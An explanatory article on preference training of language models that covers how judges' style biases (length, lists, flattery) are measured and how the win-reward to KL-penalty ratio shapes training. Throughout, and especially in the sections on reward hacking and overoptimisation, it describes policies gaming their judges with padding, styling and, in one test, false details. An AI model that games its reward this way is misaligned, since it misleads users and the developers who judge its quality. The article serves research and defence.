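# Reward scale in pairwise preference training when judges have style biases

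## How a model is trained on pairwise comparisons

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. It adjusts how the model answers by rewarding the answers that a judge prefers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. After pretraining alone, a model mostly continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

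Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The judge that picks the better answer can be a person, a language model with written instructions, or a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers the way people would.

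### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and produces an answer by sampling from that distribution. In the simplest training step, the policy samples two answers to the same prompt and the judge picks a winner. The winning answer gets a reward of c, called the win reward, and the losing answer gets zero. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely.

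That last change follows the policy gradient. For each answer y, the optimiser moves the parameters in the direction that raises log π(y), the answer's log-probability under the policy, and multiplies the move by the answer's advantage. The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline, commonly the average reward of the answers to that prompt. With c = 1, the two rewards are 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. A baseline that does not depend on the answer makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. Many current recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws a larger group of answers and also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can completely cancel the effect of the win reward's size.

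Lambert explains that methods in this family give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so the correct fact, the heading above it and the unneeded closing paragraph are all reinforced or discouraged equally. Over thousands of comparisons, the effects on features that do not influence the verdict tend to cancel out, while the effects on features that sway the judge accumulate, whether or not those features help the reader.

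Real training runs are larger than this sketch. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, drew eight answers per prompt and trained for up to 1,200 steps, with a language model grading every answer. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA draws sixteen answers per prompt. There are several ways to choose which of them to compare with each other.

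Judges also tend to favour whichever answer they read first (or last), and developers have to correct for this before anything else. In NVIDIA's recipe, the judge compares each answer with two others, reading it first in one pair and second in the other, and the answer's reward is the average of its scores from both comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has the judge score each pair in both orders and averages the scores into a reward. For its open-weight model Beam, Reflection instead compared every answer with a fixed "anchor" answer and kept the order the same for all answers to a prompt (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Those answers all gain or lose equally from their position, so subtracting the average removes the effect.

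### From scores to win probabilities

A judge's verdicts are noisy: the same two answers can come out differently on another day or with another annotator. The standard way to describe this is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In other words, the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons can never reveal what that constant is.

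The model assumes that one number per answer is enough, which rules out cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reflection's human ratings offer some support for this assumption. Annotators rated answers on nine attributes, and a single dominant factor correlated at 0.95 with their overall preferences. But the weights of the attributes in that factor changed over time. Coverage counted most when annotators were comparing early, weak versions of Beam, and the gap between coverage and focus narrowed as Beam improved. A score fitted one month may therefore be slightly wrong the next.

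Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to which answers win, regardless of why they win. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the longer one's fitted score will be about 0.85 higher, as if it were better by that amount.

### What the training aims at

If reward were the only consideration, training would push the policy towards whatever answer scores highest, however strange. The usual remedy is a charge for straying. Developers keep the model as it was before preference training, the reference policy π₀, and look for the policy π that maximises

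expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy more often gives answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β, the KL penalty, is the amount subtracted from the reward per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include it because a reward model is only accurate on answers like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

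This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum we divide by so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two answers, a short one that the reference policy gives 80% of the time and a long one it gives 20% of the time. The long one earns a reward of 1, the short one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the long answer's 0.2 by exp(2), about 7.4, and after rescaling its probability is 65%.

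The 65% policy is the best compromise, with a net reward of 0.41 after the penalty. An unchanged policy has an expected reward of 0.20 and no penalty. A policy that always gives the long answer has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × 1.61, which also leaves about 0.20.

Equivalently, the log-odds between two answers shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Only this quotient matters, so multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes. When the reward is c for a win and 0 for a loss, an answer's expected reward is c times its probability of winning.

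Liu and colleagues set β to zero because they saw no gain from the penalty, and Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved to training on tasks with checkable answers. With β at zero, the formula no longer applies, and the ideal policy would always give the top-scoring answer. Real runs are kept from reaching that point by the learning rate, the limits many algorithms place on the size of each update, and the decision to stop training. Even with a penalty, few runs last long enough to reach the exact solution, so the formula is best read as describing the direction and strength of the training pressure.

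### Three routes from comparisons to a policy

The oldest method uses a reward model, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard in 2022. Developers collect human judgments on pairs of answers and fit a network r to them by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 point below. The fitted network then replaces the people and scores new answers from the policy throughout reinforcement learning. The fit determines how much a win is worth, which nobody sets directly, and the network also learns any preference the annotators had for longer answers.

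A developer can also skip the fitting and use a judge's verdicts directly as rewards. Reflection did this with Beam. A language-model judge compared the policy's answer with the anchor and returned one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which the recipe mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. With this method, the developer sets the value of a win in a configuration file. A language-model judge can also grade answers one at a time. Liu and colleagues mostly had their judge score each answer from 0 to 9, because comparing pairs takes far more computation when there are eight answers to a prompt.

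Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward nor fresh answers during training. It works on a stored set of pairs with known winners. The trick is to read the solution above backwards. If the best policy for a reward is π, then the reward must have been β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry only looks at differences, so that awkward term cancels. What is left is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

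−log σ( β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the recorded winner relative to the loser. Each pair is weighted by how wrong the policy still is about it. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls as the winner's relative probability rises. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO has no c to set, and β alone determines how far a recorded win moves the policy.

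### Wins that style wins

Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and a judge compares two answers. The first is "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989." The second praises the question, gives the same date in bold under a heading, adds that this was a significant moment in history, and then repeats the date. If the judge picks the second answer, it wins without being better, because the person learns nothing more from it and has to read four times as much.

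Quality is what makes an answer more useful to the person who asked: whether it is correct, covers what they needed and follows their instructions. Style is the answer's presentation, meaning its length, formatting, tone and how confident the wording sounds. Lamparth and colleagues make the distinction precise by calling a feature of an answer spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other measured features are fixed. Style bias is the part of a judge's preference that depends on presentation and remains when quality is equal.

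Style and quality are not always easy to separate. Lambert sets a one-sentence answer about sleeping better beside a long one with headings and lists, but the long one also contains advice that the short one lacks, such as getting light in the morning, so a judge who prefers it may be right. What counts as quality also depends on who writes the rubric. Reflection's nine attributes include clarity "without excessive formatting" and focus without filler, so under that rubric some of what looks like style counts towards quality.

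For the same reason, a judge's preference for long answers is little evidence of bias by itself. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 nearly always chose the longer answer when the gap in word count was large, but the study had no independent measure of which answers were better and drew no firm conclusion about bias. The bias also doesn't always favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions lengthened by filler and found that some judges preferred the longer version, one preferred the shorter version, and one was close to neutral.

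A policy in training will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward, without doing what the designer intended. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a length-biased reward raised Qwen3-8B's average answer length on one benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A modified reward produced comparable or better gains in benchmark score at 1,178 tokens, so most of the added length was unnecessary for those gains.

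Growth in length alone does not prove reward hacking, though. NVIDIA's model also produced more and more text during training, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* distinguishes this from reward hacking because most of the growth was in the model's private reasoning, which the judge never saw. Divergence between two judges' scores is stronger evidence. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training judge's scores kept rising while those of a stronger judge, kept out of the policy's training, began to fall. Similarly, with Reflection's first recipe, Beam's results on held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model.

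This can happen even when the judge is right more often than not. Suppose that, against a fixed opponent, a plain answer wins 50% of the time, a padded copy of it 65%, and an answer that is actually better 75%. Before training, the policy gives the plain answer 78% of the time, the padded one 20%, and the better one 2%. With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the solution above changes these shares to about 41%, 47%, and just under 13%. The better answer's share grows the most, more than sixfold, but the padded answer is still more common because it started with ten times the better answer's share.

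Reflection's team similarly found that it could forecast whether a bad habit would grow or shrink during training by measuring beforehand how common the habit was and how much reward it earned relative to the alternatives. The team used such forecasts to prevent template-heavy answers and needless markdown.

In the example, a smaller c would have kept the policy closer to its starting point, with less padding but also less improvement. A larger c would have raised the odds of both padded and improved answers relative to the plain answer. Anyone setting up this kind of training therefore has to decide how much to reward a win, knowing that some answers win because of their style.

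## Measuring how much of a judge's preference is style

How large the win reward can safely be depends on the judge. A judge that picks padded answers 52% of the time needs different settings from one that picks them 80% of the time. A developer can measure this rate before training with a few thousand comparisons and no policy updates. The first thing to measure is the effect of reading order, because it can easily be larger than the effect of style.

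### Judging in both orders

Suppose answer A beats answer B 70% of the time when the judge reads A first, and 54% of the time when it reads A second. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.16. If being read first adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds, A's lead without that effect is the average of the two, 0.50, which corresponds to a 62% chance of winning. The effect of being read first is half their difference, about 0.34.

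Some verdicts will flip when the order of the two answers is swapped. Discarding those pairs as noise exaggerates the style effect. Suppose a judge compares 100 short answers with padded copies, in both orders. Its verdict flips on 60 pairs, and it picks the padded copy both times on 26 and the short answer both times on 14. Among the consistent verdicts, the padded copy wins 65%. Counting each flip as half a win for each side gives 56%, which is much closer to the rate at which padding would win in training.

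Human voters rarely see the same pair twice, so their biases have to be corrected statistically. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in a new batch of votes in May 2026, voters were biased towards the model on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit, and the fitted coefficients absorb the effects.

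### Changing one feature at a time

After controlling for answer order, the developer can test style directly. They make a second version of an answer with the same content and one altered feature, such as more words, a bulleted list, bold type, hedges removed, or a compliment to the user added. A judge whose preference depends only on content should pick the altered version half the time.

Rewriting an answer to change one feature also changes others. A language model that lengthens an answer may also smooth its grammar, and the judge may then be rewarding the grammar instead of the length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the feature and the second removes it again. The judge then compares the two rewrites, so both answers include the model's unintended changes.

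They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. For the first three, the queries were single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated queries that state an opinion, and for vagueness, they mostly used researchers' questions about language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the team used the majority verdict. The team then ran four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and three general language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

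The models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The higher rate for lists doesn't make them the bigger problem, because people liked them about as much. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest figure for any feature, but on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

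A judge that agrees with people can still have a style bias, since people can share the bias. Figures on human preferences help distinguish the biases that users will probably forgive from the ones they won't.

The disagreement rate also needs a baseline. Two judges who flip coins disagree on half of all pairs, and a majority of three votes is noisy, so some of the overall 39.4% disagreement is expected where people have no firm preference. The reward models picked the flattering answer a little less often than people did, yet still disagreed with them on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. The correlations are easier to interpret. Across the features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

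Some of this bias came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none.

A fixed list of features misses whatever nobody thought to put on it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model read sampled answers alongside their rewards and propose features that might be driving the scores. Their procedure tests each proposal on matched pairs, keeps the promising ones, generates variations on them and repeats. They define the bias strength of a reward model R towards a feature as the average of

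R(answer with the feature) − R(answer without it)

over many prompts and pairs. A feature counts as a bias if this average is above zero while a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without the feature. Three models from different companies did the final rewriting, on the reasoning that an effect which appears with all three is less likely to come from one rewriter's quirks.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. Of the 17 candidates that reached the last round, 10 held up on unseen prompts. One of the stranger findings was triple spaces between words, which the search found because one sampled answer contained a typo. On questions about politics, the extra spaces raised the reward by 0.41 on average, although Claude preferred the spaced version only 3% of the time. A follow-up test on questions about made-up events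 was far more worrying, because adding false but plausible details raised the reward by 2.52. Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley-Terry model, so a lead of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% predicted chance of being preferred.

Wang and colleagues also found that a bias can depend on the kind of prompt. Over a broad mix of 512 prompts, the reward model favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold type. On 64 requests for everyday how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. A developer who measures a judge's bias on different prompts from those used in training may therefore misestimate its bias during training.

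### Putting a price on style

A judge's win rate for padded answers is hard to interpret without a win rate for better answers to compare it with. Suppose that in 100 matched pairs, the answer that is 30% longer wins 62, so its log-odds of winning are ln(62/38) = 0.49. In another 100 pairs of equal length, the answer that is one grade better on a quality scale wins 70, so its log-odds are ln(70/30) = 0.85. The extra length then has 0.49/0.85, or about 0.58, of the effect of one quality grade on the log-odds.

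At this exchange rate, an answer that is 30% longer and 0.58 of a grade worse should win half the time. One that is 30% longer and a full grade worse has log-odds of 0.49 − 0.85 = −0.36, so it wins 41% of comparisons, compared with 30% if it were the same length as its rival.

Ordinary answers differ in several ways at once, and a logistic regression estimates all the prices together:

log-odds that A beats B = p × order + q × (quality of A − quality of B) + s × (style of A − style of B)

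Here order is +1 if the judge reads A first and −1 if it reads B first. The style part can have separate terms for features such as length, lists and bold type. The exchange rate for a feature is s/q. In the example, q is 0.85 per grade and s is 0.49 per 30% of extra length.

A hundred pairs per test are too few. The standard error of the 0.49 is about 0.21, and once the uncertainty in the 0.85 is included, a 95% interval for the exchange rate runs from roughly zero to 1.1 grades. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 0.75. Extrapolating is also unwise. Two steps of 30% make an answer 69% longer and would be worth 1.16 grades if the effect grew in proportion, but the effect probably levels off at some point. The pairs should therefore cover the lengths that the policy is likely to reach.

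The quality grades have to come from a source other than the judge under test, such as experts, checkable answers, or a reference judge, which is a more trusted judge that the developer keeps out of training. Noisy grades can make the length bias look larger than it is. If longer answers in the sample tend to be better and the grades capture only part of the improvement, the regression attributes some of the rest to length. Matched pairs are a useful check on this error because the two answers in each pair are meant to have equal content.

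In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked each language-model judge for an overall verdict and for separate scores on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score across the models being compared was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The style correlation is weaker evidence of style bias than it looks, because a judge that likes an answer may raise its style score for that reason.

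Their second experiment was closer to a matched-pair test. They altered every answer from one model and measured how far its benchmark score fell:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible, with instructions to keep the factual claims | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

So the judge penalized brevity almost five times as much as a factual error. The changes differ in size, though, because one wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact, while compression and sarcasm affect every sentence. The judge in this experiment was also a small model from 2024, GPT-4o mini.

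Later work is more reassuring about rankings. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had five language-model judges compare answers on five benchmarks where the right answer is known, then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. The judges mostly preferred right answers to wrong ones, and the resulting rankings of 10 to 27 models closely matched the rankings by accuracy (Kendall's tau above 0.79). Correcting for style made little difference.

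But in 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. Whether an answer contained repetitive text could move the judge's preference from 0.81 to 0.29 in these pairs, an effect that disappeared when only one answer was correct. This matters more for training than for ranking, because two answers from the same policy to the same prompt are probably more alike in correctness than answers from two different models, so style will decide more of the comparisons. A developer should therefore use pairs drawn from the policy to estimate how much style affects the judge's preference.

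### Length-controlled win rates and leaderboards

The same regression can produce a corrected win rate. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit

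P(model wins) = σ( model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term )

The model term is the model's general lead over the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. In a simplified example, a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the fit attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers, 0.11 remains, and the controlled win rate is about 53%.

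Dubois and colleagues tested length control by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Under the raw metric, the same GPT-4 model's win rate varied with the instruction from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The controlled ranking also agreed better with human votes in Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, although with 38 models the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

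The correction creates a new loophole. A model builder could truncate answers wherever the model does badly. Short answers would then coincide with losses, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and the correction would restore the lost points. Dubois and colleagues counter this with a small penalty on φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards.

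The length-control regression can estimate the effect of length only for a model that gives both short and long answers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. One model in that study wrote answers 1,883 characters longer on average than the model it started from, so its controlled win rate may be unreliable. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey length instructions and then varied the target length, and the controlled win rate still moved between 23% and 29%. Differences of a few points between training runs may therefore still be due to length, even with length control.

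Public leaderboards apply the idea to several features of style at once. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four terms to Chatbot Arena's Bradley-Terry fit, one each for length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each term uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of their values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33).

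Length had by far the largest effect in LMSYS's fit, with a coefficient of 0.249 on a common normalised scale, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the other two roughly doubled or tripled, because answers with more formatting also tend to be longer. Measuring a judge's preference for lists without controlling for length will therefore overstate it. Correcting for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

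In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the fit to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but raw win rates mix the effect of a positive tone with the strength of the models that use it. In the fit, the coefficients for tone were small (0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral) compared with 0.238 for length, and emoji made almost no difference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another public leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time, which can sway voters even though it isn't part of the answer.

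These coefficients may not hold for a different judge or task. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to plain Bradley-Terry scores for the search leaderboard while it studied the effect.

### When length is merited

All of these corrections are open to the objection that longer answers are sometimes better because they are longer. LMSYS acknowledges this about its own method. Explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it both longer and better, and a regression on votes cannot separate the two effects.

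Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question. They suggest that someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" usually wants detail, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer. They trained reward models on human preferences between answers to questions and compared a standard model with two that suppress the effect of length on every prompt. Bal does this by adjusting the training data, and Odin by handling length in a separate part of the network. Their own model, ALBM, also separates length from quality, but adds length back with a weight that it predicts from the prompt.

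| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Bal | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Removing length uniformly lowered accuracy by three to four points, and letting its weight vary with the prompt recovered them. The two columns of errors are less informative than they appear, because Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so a model that rewards length was bound to do well on one group and badly on the other. Accuracy here also means agreement with human choices. If the annotators slightly overvalued long answers, a model with the same bias scores higher for it. The result is good evidence that people's preferences about length vary with the question, but weaker evidence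 about how much length is warranted.

One solution is to state the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the expected length is undefined for many queries, and that an explicit limit removes the ambiguity. If the limit is 100 words, a 200-word answer has failed to follow an instruction, so its length is a matter of quality.

Matched pairs only partly address the objection. They measure how much a judge favors length that adds no content, which a policy can exploit by padding. They don't measure how much the judge favors length that carries useful content, because the design removes it. The method also depends on rewriting an answer to change its length without changing its content. In the sample pair for length from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long version adds jogging or cycling for 30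 minutes a day, resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol, so the two do not match in content.

Some features can't be separated from quality even in principle. For example, a vague answer is less useful than a specific one. Removing "probably" from a sentence improves it if the writer had good grounds for certainty, and makes it misleading otherwise. Pairs that test for confident wording therefore need a known correct answer, and the developer should tally the results for right and wrong answers separately.

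To separate the effect of length from that of content, the developer can write a short answer, a padded copy, and an expanded version that is as long as the padded copy but uses the extra space for relevant content. A person checks a sample of each. Suppose the padded copy beats the short answer 62% of the time and the expanded version beats it 75% of the time. The log-odds are 0.49 and 1.10, so 0.49 is the effect of length alone and the remaining 0.61 is the effect of the added content. If one score per answer is enough to describe the judge's preferences, the expanded version should beat the padded copy about 65% of the time, which the developer can check directly. Running the test separately for factual questions, how-to requests and open-ended explanations shows where the judge favors padding and where it favors detail.

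## How the size of the win reward sets the strength of training

Developers choose both the win reward c and the KL penalty β, but the policy that training aims at depends only on c/β, the scale ratio. If every answer faces the same fixed opponent and answer y wins with probability p(y), the training objective is

c × E[p(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = c × ( E[p(y)] − (β/c) × KL(π ‖ π₀) )

where E is the average over the policy's answers. The factor c outside the brackets stretches the objective without moving its highest point, and inside the brackets c and β appear only as β/c. A win reward of 1 with β at 0.1 and a win reward of 10 with β at 1 therefore aim at the same policy, with a scale ratio of 10.

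*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers, derives the best policy step by step, and one step of the derivation shows what the ratio does. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the objective, so c × p(y) − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. With t as shorthand for c/β, any two answers then satisfy

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp( t × (p(y₁) − p(y₂)) )

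If one answer's win rate is 5 percentage points higher than another's, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by 1.1 at t = 2, 1.65 at t = 10 and 12 at t = 50. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, uses the same formula to explain reward hacking. If the judge scores the worse of two outputs slightly higher, the optimal policy shifts towards the worse one, and because the formula is exponential, the shift is large when β is small.

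Training depends on how strongly the judge prefers an answer, as well as on which answer it prefers. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies, because one puts larger gaps between the scores. A developer who replaces a reward model with another of equal accuracy may therefore change the strength of training without changing c or β.

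### A worked example with three kinds of answer

Suppose the reference policy gives a good plain answer 30% of the time, a bad plain answer 50% of the time, and a bad answer with attractive styling 20% of the time. Against a fixed opponent, the good plain answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the bad plain one 30%, and the bad styled one 65%. Quality affects the judge's verdicts, since good plain answers win twice as often as bad plain ones, but styling has a slightly larger effect, so bad styled answers win more often than good plain ones.

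The best policy multiplies each share by exp(t × win rate) and rescales. Dividing through by the good answers' term gives their share as

1 / ( 1 + (5/3) × exp(−0.3t) + (2/3) × exp(0.05t) )

The second term in the denominator is the number of bad plain answers per good answer, and the third is the number of bad styled answers per good answer. The table shows the result for several scale ratios.

| Scale ratio t | Good plain | Bad plain | Bad styled | Average win rate | KL from reference |
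|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 46% | 0 |
| 2 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 51% | 0.05 |
| 7.7 | 47% | 8% | 46% | 60% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 46% | 4% | 50% | 61% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 36% | under 1% | 64% | 63% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 11% | under 1% | 89% | 64% | 1.22 |

The share of good answers rises to a peak of nearly 47% and then falls far below its starting value. Good answers lead bad plain ones by 30 points, so even a moderate scale ratio removes most of the bad plain answers. Styled answers lead good ones by only 5 points, so they displace the good ones more slowly. By t = 10, bad plain answers make up 4% of the total, and further pressure mainly magnifies the small preference for style.

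As t increases, an answer's share grows if its win rate is above the policy's average win rate and shrinks if it is below. Good answers win 60% of the time, while the average starts at 46% and climbs as the policy drops its weakest answers. The share of good answers peaks when the average reaches 60%, at t = 7.7, and training removes them from then on. The average win rate keeps rising even then, so a developer who watches only the training reward sees steady progress.

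The rule also gives a formula for the best scale ratio:

t* = ln( (0.50 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.05) ) / 0.35 = ln(15) / 0.35 ≈ 7.7

The numerator is the share of plain bad answers times the amount by which their win rate falls below that of good answers. The denominator is the share of styled answers times the amount by which their win rate exceeds that of good answers. The 0.35 is the gap between the win rates of styled and plain bad answers. If styled answers won 75% of the time instead of 65%, the best ratio would be 3.6 and the good share would peak at 37%. If they won 61% of the time, the best ratio would be about 14 and the good share would peak at 56%. If they won less often than good answers, the good share would have no peak and would approach 100% as t grew.

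Great precision isn't needed here, because the good share stays within two points of its maximum between t = 5 and t = 11. But the same scale ratio applies to all prompts, and the judge's bias may vary between them. A ratio of 14 would suit prompts where styled answers win 61% of the time but overshoot on those where they win 75%.

### If good answers can also be styled

The example left out good answers with attractive styling, which would probably win more often than good plain answers or bad styled ones. Suppose these good styled answers make up 5% of the reference policy's answers, the share of good plain answers falls to 25%, and the good styled answers win 85% of the time.

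| Scale ratio t | Good plain | Good styled | Bad plain | Bad styled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 33% | 27% |
| 10 | 21% | 50% | 2% | 27% |
| 20 | 3% | 90% | under 1% | 7% |

The total share of good answers now rises throughout training, to 71% at t = 10, 93% at t = 20 and more than 99.9% at t = 50, but plain answers disappear. At the start of training, one good answer in six has styling, and at t = 50 practically all of them do. A test of correctness would show only improvement, even if readers now had to get through padding to find every answer. A developer may accept this where the styling is harmless.

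The outcome also depends on how often the reference policy gives good styled answers. If only one in 10,000 of its answers is good and styled, instead of one in 20, good styled answers do not overtake bad styled ones until t is about 38. At t = 20, bad styled answers still make up over 60% of the total. In a real run, good styled answers might never overtake bad styled ones, because training can only reward answers that the policy samples, and a few samples per prompt will rarely include a one-in-10,000 answer.

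### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers saw this rise and fall in experiments before anyone had worked out much of the theory. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called it overoptimisation, meaning that the reward used in training keeps rising while the quality it stands for declines. Measuring quality with people would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

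They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

fitted well, with a and b depending on the proxy (the two constants have no connection with β). For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, the better fit was d × (a − b × d). Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 7 and is back where it started at a KL of about 55.

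Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so developers could train against them for longer before quality fell. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, since quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had barely learned anything.

In the three-answer example, the decline comes from a constant preference that compounds. Gao and colleagues attribute such declines mostly to a different mechanism, in which the policy drifts towards answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. They report seeing policies write very long answers where short ones were preferable. The two mechanisms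 can operate together, and a gold curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. If the policy has drifted towards unfamiliar answers, a style bias measured on the reference policy's answers will understate the bias that matters later in training.

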